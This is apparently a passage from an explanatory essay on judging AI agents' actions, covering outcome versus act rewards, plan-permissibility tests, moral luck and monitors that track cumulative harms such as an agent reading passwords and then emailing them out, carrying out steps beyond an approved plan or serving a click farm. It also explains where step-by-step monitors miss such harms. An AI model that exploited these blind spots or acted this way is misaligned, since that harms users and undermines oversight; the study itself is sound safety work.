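| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row gives a strong reason to judge outcomes. People rated the two assistants almost the same before they knew the result, even though one was leading most of its users into decisions they would regret.

These outcomes were easy to simulate. A table can show whether a television has 8K resolution, and the person who rates the purchase also has to live with it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex, multi-stage processes. An agent's actions can also harm people who never rate anything, such as those in the village below the reservoir. The world model would have to include them, and a norm model would have to judge the result on their behalf.

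### A reward for the act or for the joint payoff

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained the same small language model, Gemma2-2b, with one reward that depends on the act and another that depends on the outcome. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in that round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The model read the payoffs and each player's previous move, then chose.

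The act reward is −3 if the agent violates the norm "do not defect against an opponent who previously cooperated" and zero otherwise. The outcome reward is the sum of both players' points. The table covers the case where the opponent cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent's move | Opponent's move | Points (agent, opponent) | Act reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
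| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 0 | −3 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | −3 | 2 |

If the opponent defected in the previous round, the act reward is zero in every row, so the norm allows retaliation. The outcome reward always favours cooperation by 2 points.

The outcome reward is also 4 in both middle rows, though in one the agent exploits the opponent and in the other the opponent exploits the agent, because the total points don't show who gained at whose expense. An agent that cooperates gets an outcome reward of 6 or 4 depending on the opponent's simultaneous move, which the agent can't control, but its act reward is the same in both cases. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence in a similar way. It measures morality in the prisoner's dilemma by how often an agent cooperates, whatever its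 opponent does, and reports the agent's earnings separately.

Both rewards worked in training. Against an opponent that copied the agent's last move, the model with the act reward almost never broke the norm, and the model with the outcome reward learned mutual cooperation. When Tennant and colleagues moved the trained models to other games, the model trained on joint payoff kept cooperating almost every time, even in a game where the highest joint payoff sometimes requires defection. It had learned a habit that produced good outcomes in the original game, but it didn't reliably work out which action would produce them in a new one. Judging outcomes during training therefore doesn't guarantee an agent that reasons about outcomes.

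The original game can't show which reward is better when the two conflict, because constant cooperation satisfies both. Later work suggests that the choice of training game matters for real use. In *Pedagogical Games* (2026), models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings, but only when they trained on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared pool. Two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect.

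### The arithmetic of scoring states

An agent passes through many states in one run, so an outcome judge's scores for those states have to be combined. Suppose the judge gives each state *s* a value *v*(*s*), which in the reservoir example is 0 when the level is at least 40 and −30 when it is lower.

The simplest rule adds up the values of all the states the agent reaches. The sixteenth watering takes the level to 36, and nothing refills the reservoir. If the run ends there, the agent loses 30. If the run continues until the judge has scored the level ten times, the agent loses 300. For a village without enough water this may be about right, because ten hours of shortage are worse than one. But a deleted file is lost only once, and penalizing the agent for it at every later step mostly measures how long the run lasted. The rule also rewards an agent for postponing the harm until the last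 moment, or for ending the run early.

Judging the outcome also gives the agent no reason to stop watering once the level is below 40, because the agent loses 30 an hour either way. If each watering still earns 1, it does best to carry on until the reservoir is empty.

Scoring changes in value avoids the repeated charge. The agent gets *v* of the new state minus *v* of the old one at each step. Over a run of *T* steps, every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

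$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t)\big] = v(s_T)-v(s_0)$$

The agent now loses 30 for the sixteenth watering, however long the run lasts. But if rain later refills the reservoir to 60, the agent gets the 30 back, and the total is zero even if the village went without enough water for a week. The rule in the original example, which subtracts 30 only the first time the level falls below 40, has neither problem, but the judge needs a record of whether the level has been below 40 before.

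The cancellation helps engineers avoid a known failure. A simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving towards a goal, with no matching penalty for moving away, learned to ride in circles. Under the difference rule, a full circle earns nothing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of this type to rewards that lack the difference form. It also proves that adding a reward with the difference form never changes which policy is best. Without further assumptions about the task, no other added reward guarantees this, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward. However, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has used simpler rewards without this guarantee.

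The guarantee is a drawback for a norm model. It applies when a run goes on forever with later rewards counting for less, or when every run ends in the same final state. In both cases, the judge's scores add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they may speed up learning but can't make the agent prefer a more acceptable policy. The judge can have a lasting influence only if runs can end in states with different values. Its total then depends only on the first and last states, not on the route between them.

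#### Two routes to the same end state

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn an old camera into $50. A neighbour has $50 and would be happy with the camera at that price. On the first route, the agent offers the neighbour the camera, the neighbour agrees and pays, and the agent delivers it. On the second, the agent takes $50 from the neighbour's account without asking, then leaves the camera on the doorstep. The values in the table are invented.

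| Moment | Who has what | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | User: camera. Neighbour: $50 | 60 | |
| After the money moves | User: camera and $50. Neighbour: nothing | 20 | −40 |
| End | User: $50. Neighbour: camera | 70 | +50 |

The sale and the theft pass through exactly these states, so the changes in value add up to +10 for each. Adding up the values instead of the changes doesn't distinguish them, and neither does having the judge check the middle state. The only difference is that the neighbour agreed to the sale but not the theft, which a list of possessions doesn't record.

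A defender of outcome judging can reply that the list is too short. If the neighbour finds out and gets angry, the end states differ, and a fuller description would show it. That reply works for thefts that people notice. But a state has to include the past only where it affects the future, and a theft that nobody notices may not affect it. The designer can still add an entry such as "money taken without consent". The judge would then reject the second route, but only because somebody had already decided that this kind of act was worth recording.

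### Should a reckless act that ends well pass?

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database to free up space without checking for a backup. There happens to be one, so nobody loses anything, and a norm model that judges the resulting state approves the deletion. If a second agent does the same thing where no backup exists, the model rejects it.

Resultant luck is luck in how a person's actions turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of two otherwise careful drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the way. Many people would blame that driver more. Yet neither driver controlled where the child was, and it also seems plausible that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under their control. The encyclopedia calls this idea the Control Principle.

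The law is divided too. The United States generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, a model for state legislation, prescribes equal punishment for attempted and completed crimes in at least some cases. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why someone whose attempt fails by accident should get a lighter sentence than someone who succeeds, if both are equally dangerous and wicked.

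Part of the conflict goes away when we separate the things people judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judging states as good or bad from judging acts as right or wrong, and both from blame. A child's death is terrible whatever one thinks of the driver, so a norm model that judges outcomes can be right about the death and still be a poor guide to which driver was careless.

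A norm model makes this harder, because it predicts people's judgements, and people often judge by results. An accurate model that is given the outcome will probably predict approval of the lucky agent. Its designer has to decide whether to correct people's judgements on this point or reproduce them.

Language models can have a similar bias. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave eleven models a choice between two tools for a routine task, with a log showing that one tool was clearly more reliable. In a previous run, an agent had used the more reliable tool, which failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then read the lesson along with the log. These sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed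 little or no effect. The effect was also much smaller when the log included an explicit statement that failures were independent.

The experiment concerns practical choices, but a norm model that writes or reads reports of past runs could make the same mistake. Instructing the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known at the time lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%, so this instruction only partly works.

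#### Judging the expected outcome

The standard reply to moral luck is to judge an act by its expected outcome, the probability-weighted average of the possible results. Suppose that deleting the database without checking saves a minute, worth 1 point, and carries a 5% chance of a 1,000-point loss. The expected result is 1 − 50 = −49. A norm model that judges observed outcomes would approve about 95 of every 100 such deletions, while one that judges expected outcomes would reject all 100.

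Training on observed outcomes can lead to the same answer. A Q-value is an expected total, so if an agent deletes databases many times in training, the luck averages out. The 5% of deletions that end in disaster will then outweigh the minutes saved. Resultant luck is therefore mainly a problem when a judge rules on a single run, or when the harm is so rare that training hardly ever includes it.

Judging expected outcomes instead of actual ones still misses harms in how the agent reaches an outcome. The sale and the theft of $50, for example, have the same expected outcome as well as the same actual one.

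It is also unclear whose probabilities the judge should use. The careless agent may have assumed that a backup existed and so estimated that the deletion was safe. If the judge accepts that estimate, it excuses the agent because the agent didn't check. If the judge uses the true facts, it condemns an agent that did check and found a record that wrongly listed a backup. The sensible standard is what the agent knew or could easily have found out. Applying it requires deciding how much checking a careful agent should do, which is a norm about conduct and can't be derived from the value of the final state.

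Luck can also affect which situations an agent meets. The encyclopedia calls this circumstantial luck and gives the example of Nazi collaborators who might have led exemplary lives if their employers had moved them to Argentina in 1929. An agent that works only in folders that contain nothing valuable can delete carelessly, and each deletion will have a good expected outcome. The habit becomes dangerous only when someone gives the agent access to something that matters.

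Rare disasters are hard to judge because a small error in the estimated probability can reverse the verdict. Suppose an action gains 1 point but might cause a loss of 5,000. If the chance of that loss is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.5 points and the action passes, but at 1 in 1,000 the expected loss is 5 points and the action fails. Experience may not show which figure is right, because even at 1 in 1,000 an agent has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand runs without a disaster.

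## How is a whole plan judged?

The sale of the camera and the theft end in the same state, so a judge that checks only who owns what can't tell them apart. The written plans show the difference, because one includes asking the neighbour and the other includes taking the money. A judge that reads the plan can also flag a problem before the agent acts. But a plan contains many actions as well as a final outcome, and ethical theories differ on how much each should count.

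Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, turned several of these theories into exact tests. They work in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. They argue that judging each action in isolation isn't enough. For instance, a utilitarian judge that rejected every action that makes things temporarily worse would never let an agent buy seed, even if the harvest would repay the cost many times over.

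### Four tests of a plan

In this setting a state is a list of facts, and an action changes some of them. A function *u* gives each action and fact a negative number if it is morally bad, zero if it is neutral and a positive number if it is good. A state's value is the sum of the numbers for the facts that hold in it. Lindner and colleagues let whoever builds the system choose the numbers. A norm model could supply them, and the tests would then combine its scores for single actions and facts into a verdict on the plan.

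*Act-deontology* requires that no action in the plan is bad in itself. For a plan made up of the actions *a*₀ to *a*ₙ₋₁, this means:

$$u(a_i) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

*Utilitarianism* requires that the plan's final state *s*ₙ is at least as good as any state the agent could have reached:

$$u(s_n) \ge u(s') \quad \text{for every reachable state } s'$$

This standard is demanding because a plan fails if any other sequence of actions leads to a better state, even if the agent doesn't achieve its goal in that state.

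*Do-no-harm* allows a bad fact in the final state only if the plan didn't cause it. To check, the judge replays the plan with different sets of actions left out. If the bad fact disappears in any replay, the plan fails.

The judge has to try leaving out sets of actions, because leaving out one at a time can miss a harm. Suppose sixteen waterings take the reservoir from 100 units to 36, below the village's limit of 40. Leaving out any one of them keeps the level at 40, so a judge that tried one omission at a time would reject the plan. Seventeen waterings take the level to 32, but the same judge would accept them, because leaving out any one still leaves only 36.

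Comparing the plan with doing nothing isn't enough either. Suppose the reservoir starts at 36, and the agent refills it to 60 and then waters the field until the level is back at 36. The village ends up as it would have if the agent had done nothing. The plan still fails the do-no-harm test, because the village would have had enough water if the agent had refilled the reservoir and not watered the field.

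The test permits a harm that the agent repairs before the plan ends, such as a week of shortage followed by a refill. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers who want to count such harms add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

The fourth test is the *principle of double effect*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, this principle sometimes permits a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the version for plans, all of the following must hold:

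1. The plan passes the act-deontology test.
2. At least one fact in the agent's goal is good.
3. No fact in the agent's goal is bad.
4. No bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The value of the final state is above zero.

To check the fourth condition, the judge deletes the bad effect from one or more of the actions, leaves everything else in place and replays the plan. If the agent then fails to reach its goal, the bad effect was a means to that goal.

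Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one man. If we delete his death from the story, the five still survive, so his death is a side effect. In the other version, the bystander can push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body. If we delete his lying dead on the track, the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means. Only pulling the lever passes the double-effect test. The utilitarian test permits both acts, and do-no-harm forbids both.

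The fifth condition is meant to ensure that a plan does more good than harm, but its formula adds up the value of every fact in the final state, including facts the agent never affected. A plan that does more harm than good could therefore pass in a prosperous region because of the good things already there. Comparing the final state with what would have happened without the plan would fix this.

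### Sixteen waterings under each test

Suppose the irrigation agent has sixteen days and can water the field once a day. Watering is neutral in itself. Each watering adds 1 to the value of the final state, and a village short of water subtracts 30. Fifteen waterings lead to the best reachable state, with a value of 15, and that plan passes all four tests. The table shows the results for other plans, including two variations on the sixteen waterings.

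| Plan and stakes | Final value | Act-deontology | Utilitarianism | Do-no-harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten waterings | 10 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Sixteen waterings | −14 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Sixteen, if the shortage costs only 10 | 6 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Sixteen, if they alone save a crop worth 40 | 10 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In the last row, the waterings have value only if the crop survives, which takes at least sixteen of them. Any shorter plan therefore ends with a value of 0.

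The tests give different verdicts on sixteen waterings, although they all use the same facts. Act-deontology permits them regardless of what happens to the village, while do-no-harm forbids them even if the crop is very valuable. The utilitarian verdict depends on what else the agent could have achieved, so ten harmless waterings fail. Double effect permits the shortage as a side effect if the total is positive, even though the agent could have avoided it by stopping a day earlier.

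The tests also differ in how much of a plan the judge must see. A plan passes the act-deontology test exactly when each of its actions does, so a step judge that reads one action at a time can apply it perfectly. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, enforce it by removing the bad actions from the planner's list before planning starts. The utilitarian test needs only the final state and the alternatives to it, so it suits an outcome judge. Do-no-harm and double effect depend on how the actions combine, so a judge needs the whole plan to apply them. A designer who limits a norm model to reading single actions therefore rules out some ethical theories.

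Double effect also requires the judge to know the agent's goal. Suppose the agent's goal is to make the villagers buy bottled water from the company it works for. It could drain the reservoir with the same sixteen waterings, but the shortage would now be its means of selling water, so the plan would fail the fourth condition however much the sales were worth. A record of waterings and water levels would look the same in both cases.

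Other versions of the principle would change some entries in the table. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises the principle for single actions. Its version requires the net benefit to exceed a positive threshold, so the plan worth 6 would fail if the threshold were 10. It also adds up benefits and harms over time, so a long shortage counts for more than a short one. The paper's informal definition also requires that the agent would rather not have been in the situation, but the formal version omits this condition because it is hard to compute.

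### How much computation the tests need

Lindner and colleagues prove how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a given plan passes each test.

| Test | Difficulty | What the judge has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Act-deontology | Polynomial time | A bad action in the plan |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | A set of actions whose removal prevents a harm |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | A set of harmful effects whose removal defeats the goal |
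| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete | A better state that some other plan reaches |

Judging a plan by act-deontology takes one pass through the plan. Judging it by do-no-harm is co-NP-complete, which means that a rejection is easy to confirm but an approval may not be. Given the right set of actions to leave out, anyone can replay the shortened plan and see that the harm disappears. To approve the plan, the judge has to show that no such set exists, and sixteen actions have 65,536 subsets.

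The proof turns a standard type of logic puzzle into a plan. Some of the plan's actions each set one variable of the puzzle to true, and leaving out an action keeps its variable false. Choosing which actions to leave out therefore means choosing the variables' values, and the harm is avoidable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No known method solves all puzzles of this type quickly.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in co-NP. To show that the utilitarian test is one of them, Lindner and colleagues imagine a plan that earns one easy point. An agent can earn a second point only by solving another planning problem, which can be of any difficulty. The plan for the easy point is permissible only if the other problem has no solution, so the judge must find out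 whether it has one before approving the plan.

The same difficulty applies to a stricter version of do-no-harm modelled on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. Under the ordinary principle, an agent that does nothing always passes. The stricter principle also rejects a plan, including doing nothing, if any other plan would have prevented a harm. In both versions of the trolley problem, no plan passes the stricter principle.

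These are worst cases, and many real plans are easier to judge. For example, the 16 waterings are interchangeable, so only the number left out matters, and the judge has to check 17 cases instead of 65,536. But unless these problems are much easier than they seem, a norm model that returns a verdict quickly can't be applying the harder tests exactly to every plan. It must be relying on patterns that usually go with harm.

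A designer can also choose a test that takes less computation. Krarup and colleagues say that a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. Checking this takes only one pass through the plan, but a plan can fail because of harm that would have happened anyway. Sometimes that is the better result. If the village is already short at 36 units and the agent drains the reservoir completely, the plan fails this test but passes the original do-no-harm test, since the village would have been short in any case. The original test would also catch the harm if the list of facts distinguished a low reservoir from an empty one.

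The results don't show that following rules always takes less computation than calculating consequences, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) warns against drawing that conclusion about deontology as a theory. In practice, following rules also requires the ability to recognise a suitable response to each situation, which is very hard to achieve. The one-pass test avoids that work only because somebody has already labelled every action.

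### Does an act depend on what the agent will do next?

All four tests assume that the agent carries out the plan. If the agent might stop halfway, a first step that makes sense as part of the plan can be a mistake. Philosophers have debated this problem since the 1970s, mostly through the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, devised the original version in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made it well known.

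*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives a version in which a student who is about to give a job talk asks the professor to review the paper. The professor can accept and write the review, but after accepting would freely choose not to write it. The values below are invented.

| What the professor does | What the student gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | A first-rate job offer | 10 |
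| Declines, so the student asks someone else | A second-rate job offer | 6 |
| Accepts and doesn't write the review | No job offer | 0 |

*Possibilism* holds that an agent ought to do an act if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform. The best series begins with accepting, so the professor ought to accept. *Actualism* holds that an agent ought to do the act that would lead to the best result, given what the agent would do afterwards. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 6, so the professor ought to decline.

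The disagreement corresponds to two ways of calculating a Q-value:

$$q_\pi(s, \text{accept}) = 0 \qquad q_*(s, \text{accept}) = 10$$

Here *q*π assumes that the professor will keep following their actual policy π, and *q*∗ assumes the best possible policy from then on. An actualist judge would use *q*π and a possibilist judge would use *q*∗. For the irrigation agent, the first watering is worth 15 if the agent will stop in time and −14 if it will water the field sixteen times. If switching the agent off is worth 0, a possibilist would let it start watering in either case, while an actualist would switch off the agent that won't stop.

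The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome. The professor who accepts because it's part of the best plan, but never writes the review, leaves the student with no offer, and the theory would still require accepting if far more were at stake than a job. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, but may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that the review won't get written.

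Actualism faces the opposite complaint, that it lets people off too easily. The professor escapes a duty to help just by being unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a much worse case, a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Although he could easily kill nobody on either day, actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today because of what he would do otherwise.

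#### One verdict for the act and another for the plan

Jackson and Pargetter defend a form of actualism in which what the professor ought to do depends on the options being compared. The professor ought to decline if the options are "accept" and "decline", but ought to accept and then write the review if the options are whole sequences of actions. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains that they treat choosing the set of options as separate from evaluating the options in it.

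This means giving up the obvious-sounding principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Possibilists keep the principle. Applied to a norm model, it implies that approving a plan means approving each of its steps. On Jackson and Pargetter's view, a judge could approve the plan "accept and write" and reject the step "accept" without contradiction.

The professor can't follow both verdicts, but Jackson and Pargetter deny that this forces anyone to do wrong. If the professor did accept and write the review, accepting would not lead to a missing review, so the professor would have no obligation to decline.

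That reply works only if there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that it fails if the professor is only very likely not to write the review. Suppose the chance that the professor writes the review after accepting is 5%. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.5, well below the 6 for declining. Even if the professor accepts and does write the review, accepting had the lower expected value at the time, so the obligation to decline remains. With these values, accepting is better only if the chance of a review is above 60%.

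The same essay concludes that obligations apply only to single acts, since nobody can perform a whole sequence of acts by deciding to do so now. On this view, accepting and writing the review would be desirable, but the professor's only obligation is to decline.

Whether a software agent settles its later steps by deciding now depends on how it works. An agent that submits all its commands as one fixed program does. An agent that chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one is more like the professor. Securitism, an intermediate position in the debate, counts a future act among an agent's options only if the agent can ensure that act by what it decides now. On that view, judging a whole plan makes most sense when the agent is committed to carrying it out.

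#### A judge is in the position of an adviser

Much of the dispute matters less for a norm model that checks someone else's actions. Suppose the professor asks a friend for advice, and the friend knows that the professor will never write the review. Critics of possibilism say that the friend should obviously recommend declining. Many possibilists agree, but their reason is that the friend can control only the advice, and the best the friend can do is get the professor to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

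Much like the friend, a norm model that can block an agent's actions can't make the agent finish a good plan, so both theories seem to support using a realistic prediction of what the agent will do. That prediction should include the norm model's own later actions. If the norm model can reliably block the sixteenth watering, the first is worth 15 even when the agent would never stop by itself. This works only for harms that come from doing something, because the norm model can prevent a watering but can't make the professor write.

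### Do people review plans more carefully than single steps?

The user of a coding agent is often in the adviser's position too. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

That may be true, but the figures come from ordinary use and don't compare equivalent cases. Anthropic says that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. A user may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring another design or wanting one detail changed.

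A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user would reject any single step 3% of the time, independently of the others, and rejects a plan if any step in it seems wrong. The chance of rejecting a plan with sixteen steps is then

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

This matches the observed figure without assuming that users take extra care. The match is a coincidence, because Anthropic doesn't report how many steps a typical plan has, and objections to different steps are unlikely to be independent. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% could arise even if people paid equal attention to both.

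In a controlled comparison, researchers would give two randomly chosen groups of reviewers the same work with the same planted faults. One group would see the work as a plan and the other as a series of requests. The researchers would then count how many faults each group caught and how much harmless work it rejected. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers didn't include this comparison, because the planted command always appeared as a single request.

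Even a careful review of a plan covers only what is written in it. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of the instructed plan. Giving the agent the standard plan helped it fix more software problems, and reminding it of the plan periodically reduced plan violations and improved results further. Agents without an explicit plan fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. A user's approval of a plan is therefore more useful if the agent is reminded of the plan, but it still doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

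Measuring whether an agent followed its plan is different from judging the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), an evaluator reads the user's goal, the declared plan and the record of the run. It divides the plan into units and scores from 0 to 3 how many the agent completed. A unit counts only if actions or observations in the record support it, so the agent can't earn credit just by mentioning a step in its reasoning. The evaluator ignores whether the plan was good and whether the task succeeded.

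This measure is designed to find steps the agent left out, but added steps can matter more to a user who has approved a plan. If the user approves fifteen waterings and the agent carries out sixteen, the agent has completed every unit of the plan and could still get full marks. To catch the extra watering before it happens, a judge would have to compare each proposed action with the approved plan.

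## How can acceptable steps add up to a harm?

Often there is no approved plan to compare an agent's actions with. The judge then has to notice when the actions are leading to a *cumulative harm*, a harm that arises from several steps that are each acceptable on their own. Such harms can arise in at least five ways, and the judge needs to know something different to detect each one.

### Five kinds of cumulative harm

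At the reservoir, a total crosses a limit, so the judge needs only the water level and the village's limit.

Other harms come from a combination of different actions. To repair a login page, an agent may have to read a file of passwords and then email a contractor about the work. Each action is fine alone, but together they can put the passwords in the contractor's inbox. Counting emails isn't enough to detect this harm, because no number of them can leak the passwords if the agent never opened the file. The order matters too, since an email sent before the agent read the file can't contain the passwords.

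Sometimes actions that would be acceptable alone are wrong as a pattern. A single unwanted message, for example, is rarely harassment. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, which requires conduct on at least two occasions when there is one victim. United States law treats some cash deposits similarly. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a transaction to avoid that report is a federal offence called structuring. The total isn't restricted, since anyone may deposit $12,000 at once. Two deposits of $6,000 on successive days might be structuring or a shop's normal takings, depending on the depositor's purpose, so a judge that sees only a list of deposits can suspect the offence but can't establish it.

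An agent can also do wrong by never doing something it should. Suppose a man borrows $200 from a friend and promises to pay it back, without naming a date. On any one day, he does nothing wrong by going to work, buying food and leaving the repayment for later. If every day goes like this, the friend never gets the money. A model that judges one step at a time would flag none of these steps, because the man never proposes to keep the money.

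A deadline makes omissions easier to judge. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, discusses a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone more or less never seems to matter, so he always has a reason to start a little later, and he never starts. In a more precise version, the cairn takes fifteen stones at half an hour each, and the shepherd has ten hours. A judge can then work out that he must start within two and a half hours and can object if he proposes anything else after that, whereas the loan case has no such cutoff.

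Finally, the harm may arise only across many runs. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A trajectory judge that reads one run at a time would approve every run.

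### Predicting a violation from what the agent has already done

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, study combinations, mainly those in which an agent reads sensitive data and then sends something out. They define *safety drift* as a sequence of actions that each appear safe in isolation but together produce an unsafe outcome. If τ is the record of the run, then

$$\text{safe}(a_t \mid \text{context}_t) = \text{true for all } t, \quad \text{yet } \tau \text{ violates a safety property}$$

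They argue that judging each step separately "fundamentally cannot detect safety drift". That is true of a judge that sees only the current action, but a judge that reads the whole history at each step could object to the email, just as it could object to the sixteenth watering.

Their own monitor also relies on the past, in a very compressed form. It keeps three entries:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on five levels from none to credentials
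- the most powerful tool it has used, on four levels from reading files to using the network
- how far anyone could still reverse what it has done, on three levels

The entries for data and tools can only rise, so an agent that has read a password file counts as exposed to passwords for the rest of the run. Twelve fixed rules convert the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, called safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent reaches "violated" if it has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

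The researchers then estimated how often agents move from one level to another. They ran Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 40 simulated tasks, which gave 357 runs, and used 285 of these for the estimates. An agent at the mild level has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of rising to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. If *P* is the table of all these probabilities, the chance that an agent at level *i* commits a violation within *h* steps is

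$$\Pr(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps}) = [P^h]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

An agent at the mild level can commit a violation within two steps in three ways. It may commit one at once (0.13), stay at mild and then commit one (0.74 × 0.13), or move to elevated and then commit one (0.13 × 0.07). The total probability is about 24%, and it rises to 46% within five steps.

The monitor has a separate table for each of four kinds of task, and it intervenes when the predicted chance of a violation passes a threshold. The researchers tested it on the other 72 runs, 38 of which ended in a violation.

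| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The monitor warned of violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead. This may not show that tracking an agent's steps helps, because whether a run ended in a violation varied mostly by kind of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and debugging. In a test set with the same proportions, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before it started, and nothing else, would catch 36 of the 38 violations and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs. Those rates, 94.7% and 11.8%, are exactly the monitor's scores.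 The monitor's advantage over the language models may therefore come mainly from data on how often each kind of task goes wrong.

The labels are also crude, because the rules are based on whether an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, not on what the email contained. An agent that removed every private detail could still be labelled as committing a violation, and a language model that rightly approved its email would be scored as wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks.

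Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from their model, in which "violated" is the only level an agent can never leave and there is no level for finishing the task, so even a tiny risk per step becomes a certainty over an endless run. They recommend using the chance of a violation within a task's expected length, because real agents finish and stop. In system administration and debugging, that chance stayed below 5% over five steps.

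A short record can replace a long history when a designer knows which facts to keep, regardless of this monitor's test results. But the record of data and tools would not help with the unpaid loan, and some norms cannot be scored one step at a time.

### Summaries of summaries

A record that starts over with each run also can't reveal a click farm. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. AI companies typically monitor misuse with classifiers that reduce each interaction to a score, then combine the scores into a figure such as a user's violation rate. Suppose a classifier gives each request to click a button a 1% chance of being harmful. The scores leave out what the requests have in common, so the average over 5,000 requests is still 1%, the same as for an honest tester who makes a single request.

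In 2025, Sumers and colleagues described a system that Anthropic uses alongside such classifiers. It works in two stages:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. The original may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, or word fragments, and include images. The summary takes up a few hundred tokens and covers the user's intent, any real-world outcome and details such as the language used.
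2. A language model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It describes possible harms, assigns a harm level and cites typical interactions so that a human reviewer can check the originals.

The second stage judges a user's whole record, a larger unit than a step or a trajectory. It can detect that thousands of separate requests all involve clicking on advertisements, because the summaries describe what each request did. The model also has instructions to flag obvious harms that its guidelines don't list, and it flagged one such harm, attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

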